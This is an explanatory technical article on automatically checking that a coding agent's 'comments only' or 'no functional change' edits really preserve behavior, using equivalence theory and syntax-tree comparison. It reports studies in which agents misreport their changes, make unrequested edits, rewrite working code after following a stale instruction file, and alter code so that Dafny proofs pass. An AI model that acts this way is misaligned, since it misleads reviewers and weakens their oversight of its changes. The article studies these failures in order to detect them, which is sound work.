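# Automatic checks that a coding agent's change preserves behavior

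## What coding agents claim about their changes, and how often the claims are wrong

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit a code repository and run commands in it. The user writes a request in ordinary language, and the agent works on it in a loop. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in agents used at Meta, in which the model reasons about the task, takes an action such as reading a file or invoking a compiler, receives the result, and uses it to pick the next action. At the end, the user has a set of edits and a few sentences reporting on them.

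Users often ask coding agents for edits that should not change the program's behavior, such as adding comments, reformatting a file, replacing a badly chosen name, or splitting a long function into shorter ones. Such an edit is a behavior-preserving change if the program does the same after it as before, as judged by a stated observer, which is whatever we use to judge behavior, such as return values, output files, speed or error messages. When the agent finishes, it may describe its work as "comments only" or "no functional change", and the user has to decide how much to trust that description.

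### How a change reaches the main code

Programmers view a change as a diff, which lists the lines removed from and added to each file. They save the change as a commit, with a message explaining it. In many projects, the author then opens a pull request, which has a title and description and proposes adding one or more commits to the main copy of the code. Before anyone merges it, an automated build usually compiles the code and runs the project's tests, and another programmer does a code review, reading the diff and either approving it or asking for corrections.

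Suppose a user asks an agent to add comments to a 200-line file that prepares invoices and to change nothing else. The agent adds thirty lines of comments and reports that it made no functional changes. However, it also changed the condition `balance > 0` to `balance >= 0`, so customers who owe nothing now get an invoice. The file still compiles, and the tests pass unless one of them uses a balance of exactly zero. A reviewer who has read the report and is skimming past comments will probably miss the single added character.

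### Five different claims

The phrases that turn up in such reports are not interchangeable.

| Claim | What the edit may change | An edit that makes the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Comments only | The comments, and no other program text | Altering a comparison next to a new comment |
| Formatting only | Spacing and line breaks that carry no meaning in the language | Indenting a Python line differently, so that it drops out of a loop |
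| Rename only | One name, at its definition and at every use | Overlooking one of the uses |
| Refactoring | The internal structure of the code, with its external behavior intact | Merging two functions that treated an empty list differently |
| No functional change | Any text at all, so long as the program's function stays the same | Anything that makes a difference to the chosen observer |

"Comments only", "formatting only" and "rename only" describe the program's text, so anyone with both versions and a clear rule for which differences count can check these claims by comparing the two. "Refactoring" and "no functional change" describe what the program does on every possible input, and the two versions may have little text in common. A change that affects only comments can still alter behavior if some tool reads a comment as an instruction.

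In practice, "refactoring" is the label used most loosely. Developers often mix restructuring with edits that alter behavior, which *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?* (2025) discusses as "floss refactoring". *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) allows for this when it uses language models to judge refactorings. Its instructions let the model treat comment-only and formatting-only changes as harmless unless it finds a concrete problem, but forbid it to assume that a change preserves behavior just because someone labeled it a refactoring.

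### The "no functional change" tag

Programmers were claiming that their changes preserved behavior well before coding agents did. LLVM, a large open-source compiler project, uses the tag "NFC", short for "no functional change", to mark a patch as a pure refactoring or cleanup. LLVM (2014) added this definition to its documentation in September of that year. The tag usually appears in the first line of the commit message. Developers of the FreeBSD operating system and the Linux kernel write the phrase out, often as "no functional changes intended".

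The tag lowers the scrutiny a change receives, and people use it partly for that purpose. In 2016, on the users' mailing list for Swift, a programming language built on LLVM, Jacob Bandes-Storch explained that the tag reassures people by accounting for the absence of new tests or by signaling that a commit is too minor to need review. Written rules also relax checks for minor or low-risk changes. LLVM's code-review policy requires review of significant patches before they are committed, but allows review of smaller, uncontroversial ones afterwards. The Linux kernel's *KVM x86* guidelines, which govern the kernel's support for virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors, require two test suites for every patch except those with a "negligible probability of affecting runtime behavior", and give a patch that only modifies comments as an example.

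This is reasonable if the tag is right, since a renaming that runs through eighty files is tedious to read and seldom interesting. In June 2021 Luke Drummond (2021), a developer at Codeplay, opened a thread on LLVM's mailing list titled *"[NFC]" Abuse*. Drummond wanted to skip NFC commits when searching the history for the source of a fault, but twice in a week had traced crashes or failed builds back to commits with that tag. One had changed the format of the compiler's internal representation of programs, and another had reordered the parameters of a public function. Among roughly 130 NFC commits since the start of that month, Drummond found many that deserved the label, but also one that removed a command-line flag.

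In the replies, experienced developers disagreed about what the tag promises, and they did not reach a consensus. Chris Lattner, who founded LLVM, took it to cover the compiler's behavior but not the interfaces that other software calls, while John McCall counted a change to those interfaces as functional. Joerg Sonnenberger wanted to reserve the tag for changes that are trivially provable. David Blaikie objected strongly, arguing that "NFC is about intent, not about the reality" of what a patch ends up doing, and that no commit message can be more than a statement of intent.

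Blaikie is right about commit messages, and the arrangement works tolerably well among colleagues because the author is known and will be around to repair the damage. It works badly for agents. The user in the invoice example needs to know whether the diff contains anything other than comments, and a sincere statement of intent doesn't establish that. Under FreeBSD's *Committer's Guide*, committers who bring in someone else's pull request should examine all the changes and make sure they are "exactly as represented". The same rule would work for agents, but it requires reading every line, which the label was supposed to make unnecessary.

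### How often the description and the diff disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured the problem across 23,247 pull requests that five agents had opened in public GitHub repositories. They gave each request a similarity score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope term compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type term compares the kinds of file mentioned in the description with the kinds changed in the diff, so a request loses points if its description mentions new tests but its diff changes no test file. The task-type term compares the wording with the request's category, such as bug fix or refactoring. To set a threshold, two researchers labeled 600 requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned,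 and the team counted every request scoring below 0.61 as a clear mismatch.

By that measure, 406 requests, or 1.7%, had descriptions that clearly did not match the code. The rate was higher for refactoring requests, at 3.5% (54 of 1,553), and highest for miscellaneous chores, at 4.0%. It varied about twentyfold between agents: 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor, 0.9% for Claude Code, 0.8% for OpenAI Codex and 0.4% for Devin. The Claude Code figure is based on only two mismatches in 220 requests, too few to be reliable on its own.

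The team also sorted 432 partially or wholly misaligned requests by the kind of fault. Across all tasks, the most common fault was describing changes that the agent had not made (45.4%). In refactoring requests, it was understated scope (40.5%), meaning that the description left out significant changes that were in the diff. Understated scope is the more damaging fault for anyone relying on "no functional change", because an omitted change may alter the program's behavior, while a described change that was never made leaves the program as it was.

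Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched requests, against 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for most of that gap, because reviewers accepted only 8 of its 234 mismatched requests. For the other four agents together, the study's figures give an acceptance rate of 62% (107 of 172).

The 1.7% is best read as the share of requests with gross mismatches. On the hand-labeled sample, the score had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.55, so about a quarter of the requests it flagged were not clear mismatches, and it missed nearly half of the clear mismatches. If both rates held for the whole collection, the true number would be around 550 requests, or 2.4%. They may well not hold, because the researchers sampled evenly across score ranges, not at random. The count also treats partially aligned descriptions as aligned. More important here, none of the score's three terms depends on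 what the code does. The invoice edit would score well because it has a short description, a small diff and the expected kind of file. The study therefore doesn't measure how often an agent's report is accurate about thirty lines and wrong about one.

By a common convention, the label "docs" on a change means that it affects only documentation. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,478 documentation-related pull requests by agents. It found that 48.7% changed only documentation files, while 29.0% changed no documentation files, compared with 16.6% for human authors. Some of the agents' requests in that 29.0% surely broke the convention. However, the researchers identified documentation by file name and location, which can't show whether a change to a source file affected only comments. The 29.0% therefore also includes requests in which an agent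 only improved comments.

### Edits that nobody asked for

An agent's report can be wrong because it omits changes the agent made beyond the request. At Meta, Nanda and colleagues ran language-model classifiers over about 42,800 records of agent sessions from five weeks of ordinary use. They detected unrequested changes in 6.62% of the records, counting both modifications outside the request and edits to unrelated files. In a comparison of two models, the rate was 6.55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.2% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced both, and the classifiers make mistakes (the team required a precision of at least 80%), so the figures give an order of magnitude for agents of that generation.

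In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories and used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the episodes, misreported its own work in 22.58%, and gone beyond the request in 10.20%; one episode can count in several categories. More than a quarter of the misreporting episodes were also constraint violations, typically because the agent said it had met a developer's condition when it had not. These percentages are shares of the episodes that went wrong, and most sessions go reasonably well: in *SWE-chat* (2026), which supplied some of the data, 87.5% of sessions received ratings in the successful half of the scale. Tang and colleagues also found that the overall rate of such episodes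 fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while constraint violations and misreporting made up a growing share of them. Their method detects a false report only when the developer notices and objects, so it misses the more dangerous cases, in which nobody notices that a claim such as "comments only" is wrong.

A controlled experiment shows how an agent can end up rewriting code that nobody mentioned. Many projects keep an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of every session, and these files go out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file asked for one convention and the working code followed another, such as `print` versus a logging library. They asked two agents to add a feature to each project, for a total of 320 runs. In half of the runs, the user's own instruction file included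 an extra sentence that gave existing code precedence over documentation.

Without that sentence, Codex CLI, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, rewrote existing modules to match the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs. The rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20. In one project the agent replaced an enumeration with plain string constants, and the tests could no longer import it. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict between file and code in only 2 of its 80 final replies. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, mentioned it in 79 of 80 and never rewrote existing code, although it mostly followed the outdated file in the new code it wrote. With the extra sentence, Codex CLI made no such rewrites.

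Xu and Wu planted a conflict in every project, so the rate of one run in four does not estimate how often this happens in practice. They also counted a run as a rewrite only if it removed at least 20 existing lines, which excludes smaller changes. The experiment does show that a current agent may break working code while doing something else, even without a bad prompt from the user, and that products differ greatly in how candid their final replies are. A better instruction removed the fault in this setting, but users still could not tell from the reply alone whether a particular run had the fault.

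### Checking the change itself

The alternative is to have a program examine the two versions of the code and ignore what the agent wrote about them. Many such checks work on a syntax tree, which a parser builds from source code, normally without comments and spacing. A check is sound if it never passes a change that alters behavior, given its stated observer and assumptions. A false alarm is the rejection of a change that preserves behavior. A check that rejected every change would be sound, so false alarms matter as much as soundness to users. The gate is the point at which a project accepts or refuses a change according to its checks.

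In the invoice example, a gate that compared the code outside the comments before and after the change would have blocked the altered condition, regardless of the agent's report. It is much harder to check automatically that a rewritten function still returns the same result for every input. Which of the five claims can a gate check without relying on the agent's report, and under what assumptions?

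## What "the same behavior" means

The claim "no functional change" is true or false only relative to a specified observer. If a rewritten function returns the same numbers but takes a minute longer, the claim is true for a program that reads the numbers but false for a person waiting for them.

The standard definitions of refactoring do not fully specify what counts as the same behavior. Opdyke (1992), in *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks*, required a program to give the same outputs for the same inputs before and after a refactoring. Opdyke pictured a circle around the changed code, where anything inside may change as long as the results look the same from outside. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defines refactoring as a change to a program's internal structure "without changing its observable behavior", but does not specify who is observing.

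Under Opdyke's early definition, an observer sees what goes into the program's main function and what comes out. A change can fail this standard even though it compiles. In one of Opdyke's examples, a class inherits a function named `F1` and has an unrelated function of its own, `F2`. If a programmer renames `F2` to `F1`, the program still compiles, but code in that class that used to call the inherited function now calls the renamed one. Opdyke also excluded programs that depend on the size of objects or their layout in memory, because some refactorings change both.

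In *A Survey of Software Refactoring*, Mens and Tourwé (2004) noted that researchers rarely define behavior precisely, and that producing the same outputs for the same inputs is often not enough. Real-time software must also meet its timing requirements, and embedded software must stay within its memory and power limits. For example, a rewrite that doubles power consumption may be harmless on a server but a serious defect in a hearing aid.

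### Five edits to one function

The Python function `totals` below takes a list of orders, each with a customer's name and an amount in whole cents. It returns a dictionary that maps each customer's name to their total. The helper function `_check` rejects negative amounts. By convention, the underscore marks it as private, so code in other files should not call it.

```python
def _check(amount):
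    if amount < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative amount")

def totals(orders):
    result = {}
    for name, _ in orders:
        result[name] = 0
        for other, amount in orders:
            if other == name:
                _check(amount)
                result[name] += amount
    return result
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy this code without changing what it does, and the agent makes one of these edits:

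- **Faster algorithm:** it replaces the nested loops, which go through the whole list again for every order, with a single pass.
- **Error message:** it changes "negative amount" to "amount must not be negative".
- **Private name:** it renames `_check` to `_require_nonnegative`, both at the definition and at the call.
- **Key order:** it returns the customers alphabetically, where the old version listed them in order of first appearance.
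- **Log line:** it adds a statement that writes one line to the program's log on each call.

The table shows which observers would notice.

| Edit | Returned totals | File listing customers in key order | Error text | Log | Running time on a long list | Outside code calling `_check` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster algorithm | same | same | same | same | **differs** | same |
| Error message | same | same | **differs** | same | same | same |
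| Private name | same | same | same | same | same | **differs** |
| Key order | same | **differs** | same | same | same | same |
| Log line | same | same | same | **differs** | same | same |

An observer who compares only the returned totals accepts all five edits, because Python ignores key order when it tests whether two dictionaries are equal. Every other observer in the table rejects one of them. "Same" running time means within about one percent, since running time varies between runs. The log column includes only what `totals` itself writes, but if the program logs its errors, the new error wording will also appear in the log.

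Whether the behavior is the same also depends on the inputs. The two versions of `totals` return the same totals for a list but not for a generator, a Python object that supplies its items one at a time and can be read only once. Given a generator, the old version's inner loop uses up all the remaining orders during the first round of the outer loop, so the function returns a total for the first customer only, and that total omits the customer's first order. The single-pass version returns correct totals for every customer.

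### Hyrum's law

People call private functions from other files and rely on the exact wording of error messages, even though they shouldn't. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is the observation that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", regardless of what its documentation promises (*Software Engineering at Google*, 2020).

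The book's main example is the order in which a program reads items from a hash table, the data structure behind many sets and dictionaries. Most programmers know that they should not rely on this order, but some of their code does. A library may also send the items to another program, whose programmers then rely on the order without knowing that it comes from a hash table. Some languages randomize the order to prevent this. Some code now uses the randomized order as a crude random-number generator, and would break if the order became predictable again.

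Compilers have the same problem internally. In *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM*, MaskRay (2026) describes compiler code that depends on how a sorting routine happens to order equal elements. When the standard library changes, that order changes too, and the compiler's output varies from one build to the next.

The Code Whisperer's *What is Refactoring* points out that if every visible detail counts, hardly any edit preserves what Fowler calls "observable behavior", because a determined critic can find a difference in almost any nontrivial change. But Hyrum's law applies to interfaces with many users. The maintainers of a public library can't know who relies on its key order. If `totals` has only three callers, all in the same repository, someone can read them to check whether any of them does.

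*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in C. The function `shrink` should trim a box's width and height, but the old version trims only the width. The new version trims both. A second function, `usable_width`, calls `shrink` but never reads the height, so the fix doesn't change its result. Comparing the whole box therefore shows a difference between the versions, while comparing only what the caller reads does not. When all the callers are known, a tool can work out from the code what they read and use that as the observer. Otherwise a person has to choose the observer.

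Designers of checking tools decide in advance what counts as behavior, and they decide differently, so a pass can mean different things from different tools. *ARDiff* (Badihi, Akinotcho and colleagues, 2020), a tool for comparing two versions of a Java method, treats printed text as part of the return value. It assumes that the method has no other side effects, such as modifying a file, and that every run ends. *ChangeGuard* (Gröninger, Souza and Pradel, 2025), a tool for Python, lists the return value, the console output, the functions called and the exceptions raised. Comparing function calls as well as results is stricter than comparing results alone, because two versions can reach the same result through different calls.

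If a function returns a random number, two runs of the same version on the same input may give different results. Under the usual definition, the program is then not equivalent to itself, as Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman (2012) point out. One remedy is to treat the random number, or a reading of the clock, as an additional input and give both versions the same value. Charalambous and colleagues do this for external functions that both versions call. This is harder to do for programs with several threads, which are parts that run at the same time, because the results can depend on the order in which the operating system runs them.

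### Full, partial and conditional equivalence

Once we have an observer, we still have to decide on which inputs the two versions must agree. Two small bug fixes illustrate the options. The first function counts the monthly installments needed to repay a balance at 10 a month:

```python
def installments(balance):
    n = 0
    while balance != 0:
        balance -= 10
        n += 1
    return n
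```

For a balance of 30, the function returns 3. For 25, it runs forever, because the balance goes from 5 to −5 and never equals zero. Replacing `!=` with `>` fixes this. The new version returns 3 for 25, and it gives the same answer as the old one for every balance on which the old one finished.

The second function, `due(price, credit)`, returns `price - credit`, so a customer with a price of 5 and a credit of 8 owes −3. The fixed version returns `max(price - credit, 0)`, which is 0 for that customer.

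Charalambous and colleagues distinguish three notions of equivalence. In the simplified formulas below, old(x) and new(x) are what the observer sees when each version runs on input x. The arrow in old(x)↓ means the run ends, and φ is a property that marks the results worth preserving, here "the result is not negative".

| Equivalence | Requirement for every input x | `installments` fix | `due` fix |
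|---|---|---|---|
| Full | old(x) = new(x), with running forever counted as an outcome | fails | fails |
| Partial | if old(x)↓, then old(x) = new(x) | holds | fails |
| Conditional | if old(x)↓ and φ(old(x)), then old(x) = new(x) | holds | holds |

Full equivalence rejects both fixes because it requires the new version to reproduce the old one's bugs. Partial equivalence excludes inputs on which the old version never finishes, so it allows the `installments` fix. It rejects the `due` fix because the old version finished with a wrong answer. Conditional equivalence allows both fixes because it requires the new version to preserve only the old version's acceptable results.

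Charalambous and colleagues consider full equivalence too strict for a bug fix. Kawaguchi, Lahiri and Rebelo (2010) had similarly argued in *Conditional equivalence* that equivalence checking is useful for refactorings, but that most bug fixes and new features change behavior on purpose. However, a user who asks only for comments or tidier code has not asked for a fix. If an agent also repairs `due` and reports "no functional change", the report is false, even if the user is glad of the repair. Full equivalence is the right standard for a claim of "no functional change". Conditional equivalence suits a request to fix one thing and leave the rest alone, but its value depends on φ. If none of the old version's results satisfy φ, any new version passes.

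Names for the kinds of equivalence are not standardized. Godlin and Strichman (2008), in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, call two programs partially equivalent if they return the same value on every input for which both finish. By that definition, a new version that loops forever on every input is partially equivalent to any program. Their definition of full equivalence excludes this case by also requiring mutual termination, meaning that each program finishes on exactly the inputs on which the other does. Charalambous and colleagues use a stronger formula, but their tool's guarantee also covers only inputs on which both versions finish. For programs meant to run indefinitely, such as operating systems, Godlin and Strichman use reactive equivalence, which requires the same sequence of outputs for the same sequence of inputs.

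### Why no program can decide every case

No checker can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

Suppose someone had written a perfect checker for full equivalence. Take any program `M` and any input `x`, and give the checker these two functions, judging them by their return values:

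```python
def old(z):
    return 0

def new(z):
    M(x)
    return 0
```

`new` returns 0 for every `z` if `M` stops on `x`, and never returns if `M` runs forever, so the two functions are equivalent exactly when `M` stops on `x`. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether `M` stops on `x`. Since this would work for every `M` and `x`, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

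The post *Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* uses the same device, a program that first runs `M` and then imitates a known program, to prove a much broader result. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as being equivalent to the old version. Two equivalent programs either both have such a property or both lack it. If some programs have the property and others do not, no program can decide in every case which ones have it.

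Weaker definitions don't avoid the problem. If the last line of `new` is `return 1`, then `old` and `new` are partially equivalent in Godlin and Strichman's sense exactly when `M` never stops. Of the six notions of equivalence they list, only k-equivalence is decidable, and only if the program's variables have finite ranges. It considers only runs in which each loop repeats at most k times and recursive calls go at most k levels deep. A checker that uses k = 5 can miss a difference that first appears in the sixth repetition of a loop.

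### Same, different and unknown

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always finishes with the correct "same" or "different", but not one that sometimes answers "unknown". For example, a checker could answer "same" when two files are identical and "unknown" otherwise. It would always finish and never be wrong, but it would be useless for checking edits because it would answer "unknown" for all of them. A practical checker has to give definite answers for many more pairs of programs.

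An agent's edits are often easier to check because most of the code stays the same. *Regression verification* (Godlin and Strichman, 2013) gives three reasons why comparing two similar versions can be easier than proving one program correct. The old version replaces a separate description of the correct behavior, the task divides naturally into smaller comparisons, and in most practical cases the similarity supplies the facts needed to reason about loops and recursion. *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* (Strichman and Veitsman, 2016) adds that the difficulty depends on how much the programs differ in meaning, not on their size. In 2020, ARDiff settled 63 of 73 equivalent pairs and 38 of 69 non-equivalent pairs in a benchmark that included loops and difficult arithmetic.

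A short edit can still be hard to check. The two functions in the proof above differ by only one line, the call to `M(x)`. Agents sometimes make longer edits, such as Codex CLI's rewrites in Xu and Wu's experiment, and checks are likely to return "unknown" more often for changes like those.

When a sound check reports "same", users can rely on that verdict within the check's stated observer, inputs and assumptions. A "different" verdict may still be a false alarm unless it includes a counterexample, an input on which the two versions disagree, which the user can confirm by running both. Badihi and colleagues describe how false alarms arise in tools that replace code common to both versions with a placeholder. The placeholder may take values that the real code never produces, causing the tool to report a difference that cannot occur.

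An "unknown" result gives the user no information about the change. A gate that lets changes with this result through is unsound even if its checker is sound, so it should reject them or send them to a human reviewer. This delays some harmless edits, and a team that gets "unknown" for half its changes will soon be tempted to ignore the result.

Charalambous and colleagues tested their tool on 272 pairs of C programs from a public benchmark, 125 of them labeled non-equivalent, and it never wrongly judged a pair to be the same. It also found nine pairs that the benchmark had wrongly labeled equivalent, so even researchers assembling a test collection can misjudge whether two short programs do the same thing. The test supports the tool's soundness but can't prove it. The team also has a mathematical proof of soundness, which assumes that the underlying verification software is sound.

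ChangeGuard uses more cautious terms. It runs both versions on sample inputs and classifies a change as semantics-changing, likely semantics-preserving or inconclusive. The word "likely" is necessary because the versions may differ on an untested input.

### When the user meant something else

A checker may prove that a change meets its definition of "the same behavior" even when the change isn't what the user wanted. *Refactoring* (2025), an essay on the meaning of the word, distinguishes two common uses. In the strong sense, refactoring changes how code is expressed but not how it works. In the weak sense, it may change how the code works, as long as the code still meets the same requirements. The faster version of `totals` is a refactoring only in the weak sense. A user who asks an agent to "refactor this" could mean either, and few projects have requirements written in a form that a program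 can check.

This objection matters less when the mistake is serious. Gröninger and colleagues describe a change to Scrapy, a Python tool for collecting web pages, that its developers labeled "Simplify retry_times assignment statement". Scrapy retries failed requests up to a general limit, which an individual request can override. The new code read this setting with Python's `or`, which treats zero as missing, so a request with a limit of zero, meaning no retries, got the general limit instead. The developers noticed the mistake several days later and corrected it. They had not intended this change in behavior under any definition of refactoring, and checking the number of retries would have caught it.

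The objection is stronger for edits like the reworded error message. One user will consider it an improvement, while another has a script that searches for the old words. We can't prove which user is asking, but a gate can state its observer along with its verdict, for instance "Same totals and same types of error for every list of orders; key order, error wording, log and running time not compared." A user who cares about key order can then see that this result is not enough, which they couldn't tell from the phrase "no functional change".

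Sometimes the user wants one visible difference and no others. Computer Things' *Refactoring Invariants* (2024) suggests writing a small function that translates the new output back into the old format and comparing the result with the old version's output. In its example, a service that used to return a list of user names now returns a version number and a list of user IDs, so the function looks up the names for those IDs. The function records the intended change as code, and any other difference in the names still counts as an error.

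Users can avoid most of these choices by asking for a narrower edit. If an agent changes only comments in `totals`, the program's instructions stay the same, and so do the totals, key order, error wording and log. The edit can still affect anything that reads the comments or depends on details such as line numbers, which shift when someone adds a comment.

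## Comparing syntax trees to verify "comments only"

To check that a change affects only comments, a program can remove the comments from both versions and compare the rest. The hard part is deciding which characters belong to a comment, because the rules differ between languages and have edge cases.

### Filtering changed lines

The simplest check accepts a change if every added or removed line in the diff starts with a comment marker, such as `#` in Python or `//` in C and Java. This takes a few lines of script. It rejects some edits that change only comments, such as adding a comment at the end of a line of code, and accepts some that change behavior.

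In Python, a string can run over several lines, and a line inside it may start with `#`:

```python
TEMPLATE = """
# Invoice
Please pay within 30 days.
"""
```

Here `# Invoice` is a heading in a document that the program sends to customers. An agent could change it to `# Final notice`, and the filter would pass the edit.

In C, a backslash at the end of a line joins it to the next one, even in a comment:

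```c
// We save a copy in C:\invoices\
send_invoice(customer);
```

If an agent adds the first line, the second becomes part of the comment, and the program stops sending invoices. In Java, a programmer can write any character as a Unicode escape, and the compiler translates these escapes before it looks for comments. Since `\u000a` stands for a line break, the line `// Clean up \u000a deleteAll();` contains a short comment followed by a working call to `deleteAll`.

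Research on program verification has encountered the same weakness. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, often needs annotations, such as facts that hold on every pass through a loop, before it can prove a program correct. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes language models that were supposed to add only annotations but also changed the code to make the proof succeed. For example, a model changed `b := a+1` to `b := a`. The paper found that the improvised checks in an earlier benchmark, DafnyBench, missed some changes of this kind. DafnyBench's improvised method for removing annotations had also left 70 of its 782 programs unable to compile.

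Banerjee and colleagues replaced these methods with a check based on Dafny's own parser. It strips the annotations from the model's version and requires the remaining code to match the original exactly. If it doesn't, the system discards the attempt and asks the model again. The same parser-based method repaired all 70 broken programs.

### Comparing tokens

Before a compiler parses a file, it splits the text into tokens, the smallest meaningful units, such as a name, a number, an operator or a whole string. A check can split both versions the same way, discard the comments and compare the two sequences. This handles all three examples above if the check follows the language's own rules for splitting text. The Markdown heading is part of a string token, so changing it changes the sequence. In the C example, the tokens of the call to `send_invoice` disappear.

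Those rules are easy to get slightly wrong. The tool ccache stores compiled C and C++ files and reuses them when the source has not changed. It once had a "unify" mode that matched source code by its tokens, so that reformatting a file would not force a new compilation. In the announcement of version 3.7.7, Joel Rosdahl explained that the project had removed this mode because some of its faults were difficult or impossible to fix. The mode mishandled C++ raw strings, in which backslashes and quotation marks lose their usual meaning. It could also wrongly reuse an old result if the code contained `.incbin`, a directive that copies another file into the compiled program, because that file can change while the source tokens stay the same.

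Line breaks cause another problem in some languages. In this JavaScript statement, an agent has added only a comment:

```javascript
return /* The total is in cents
          and includes tax. */ total;
```

JavaScript treats a comment that contains a line break as a line break, and a line break after `return` ends the statement. Adding a multi-line comment between `return` and its value therefore makes the function return `undefined`. A check that discards comments and line breaks passes this edit because the remaining tokens are the same in both versions. Python's tokenizer produces special tokens for the end of a statement and for changes in indentation, so a check that keeps those tokens avoids this gap.

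### Comparing trees

A parser already applies all these rules when it builds a syntax tree. In the JavaScript example, the old tree has a `return` node that contains `total`, while the new one has an empty `return` node followed by a separate statement. The third version of the check therefore parses both files and compares the trees:

```text
check(old_text, new_text):
    parse both texts; if either fails, reject
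    accept if same(old_tree, new_tree), otherwise reject

same(a, b):
    if a and b are nodes:
        they must be of the same kind, and
        same(a.f, b.f) must hold for every field f
    if a and b are lists:
        they must have the same length, and
        same(a[i], b[i]) must hold for every position i
    otherwise:
        a and b must have the same type and the same value
```

A node's fields hold its content, such as the name of a function or the two sides of an addition. Parsers also attach line and column numbers to nodes, which the check has to ignore because a new comment line shifts everything below it. The last line of the algorithm compares types as well as values because `1` and `True` are equal in Python, but swapping one for the other can change what a program prints.

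Suppose the file contains one function, which adds a payment period to the day of an invoice:

```python
def due_day(issued, days=30):
    return issued + days
```

Python's *ast* module turns it into this tree, shown without positions and empty fields:

```text
Module(
  body=[
    FunctionDef(
      name='due_day',
      args=arguments(
        args=[arg(arg='issued'), arg(arg='days')],
        defaults=[Constant(value=30)]),
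      body=[
        Return(
          value=BinOp(
            left=Name(id='issued', ctx=Load()),
            op=Add(),
            right=Name(id='days', ctx=Load())))])])
```

In one edit, the agent inserts the line `# Days are calendar days.` above the `return`. The parser drops the comment, and the `Return` node moves from line 2 to line 3. Every field matches, so the check accepts the edit.

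In another edit, the agent adds the same comment and also changes `days=30` to `days=14`. The algorithm compares the module, the function's name and its two arguments, which all match. It then reaches `defaults`, finds `Constant(value=30)` in one tree and `Constant(value=14)` in the other, and rejects the edit. It can report this node to the user as the reason. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019), which collected small bug fixes in Java, used the same kind of walk through two trees to find the first node that a fix changed.

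Python programmers don't have to write this algorithm themselves. Since version 3.14, the function `ast.compare` has compared two trees and ignored positions by default.

Comparing trees is more lenient than comparing tokens. Python produces the same tree for `16` and `0x10`, and for `a + b` with or without redundant parentheses. An agent that makes such edits has changed more than comments, even though the program's instructions stay the same. Token comparison therefore suits the claim "comments only", provided that the tokens record every line break that matters. Tree comparison suits "formatting only". A gate can run both and report the stricter claim that holds.

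### Three premises

A pass supports the claim that behavior is unchanged only under three premises:

1. **Parser:** the checker builds the same tree from the text as the real compiler or interpreter.
2. **Compiler:** what the compiler produces depends only on that tree.
3. **Readers:** nothing else reads the source text.

If the compiler would build the same syntax tree from both versions and uses nothing but the tree, it produces the same program from each. That program also runs the same way if nothing else reads the source. The user therefore doesn't have to choose an observer. The check also avoids the undecidability of program equivalence, because it accepts only pairs with identical trees and rejects all others, even those that behave the same.

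| Premise | Python | Go | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Holds if the checker and the program use the same Python version | Relies on two separate parsers agreeing | Holds if the checker uses the compiler's own parser and settings |
| Compiler | Holds, apart from stored line numbers | Holds, apart from stored line numbers | Fails for a source file taken alone, because of the preprocessor |
| Readers | Has exceptions | Has exceptions | Has exceptions |

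Editing comments or documentation strings can change behavior if the edit affects directive comments, which a compiler or other tool reads as instructions, documentation strings that the program reads while running, or line numbers that something depends on.

**Python** is the easiest case. `ast.parse` calls the interpreter's own `compile` function and has it stop once it has built the tree. `compile` also accepts a finished tree as input, so the checker can compare the same trees that the compiler works from. This holds only for the Python version that runs the check. `ast.parse` can imitate an older version's grammar, but Python's documentation calls this "best-effort" and doesn't guarantee the same result, so a gate should run on the project's own version. The documentation also warns that some code parses but doesn't compile, such as a `return` outside a function. This doesn't weaken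 the comparison, since two equal trees either both compile or both fail. A very large or complex file can crash the parser, and a gate should treat a crash as a rejection.

**Go** has two parsers. According to the compiler notes in Go's repository, the compiler uses an internal parser and mostly does not use `go/parser`, which exists for tools such as the formatter `gofmt`. A checker built on `go/parser` therefore depends on the two parsers agreeing. The risk is small because both implement the same language definition, and every Go programmer who runs `gofmt` relies on much the same agreement.

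**C** has a preprocessor that rewrites the text before parsing. It inserts header files, replaces macros with their definitions and removes code that does not apply to the current settings, such as Windows code on a Linux machine. The tree therefore depends on other files and on the compiler's settings. If an agent changes a line that only Windows uses, a check running on Linux compares two trees that both lack this line, so it passes the edit. To catch such edits, the check would have to run once for every supported configuration.

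Comparing tokens before the preprocessor runs would cover all configurations at once, but it can miss changes in output because macros can turn code into text. For example, if `assert(balance>0)` fails, the program prints the condition `balance>0`. C replaces every comment with a space, so if an agent writes `assert(balance/* cents */>0)`, the program prints `balance >0` instead. This hardly matters unless a script searches for the old message.

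### Black's safe mode

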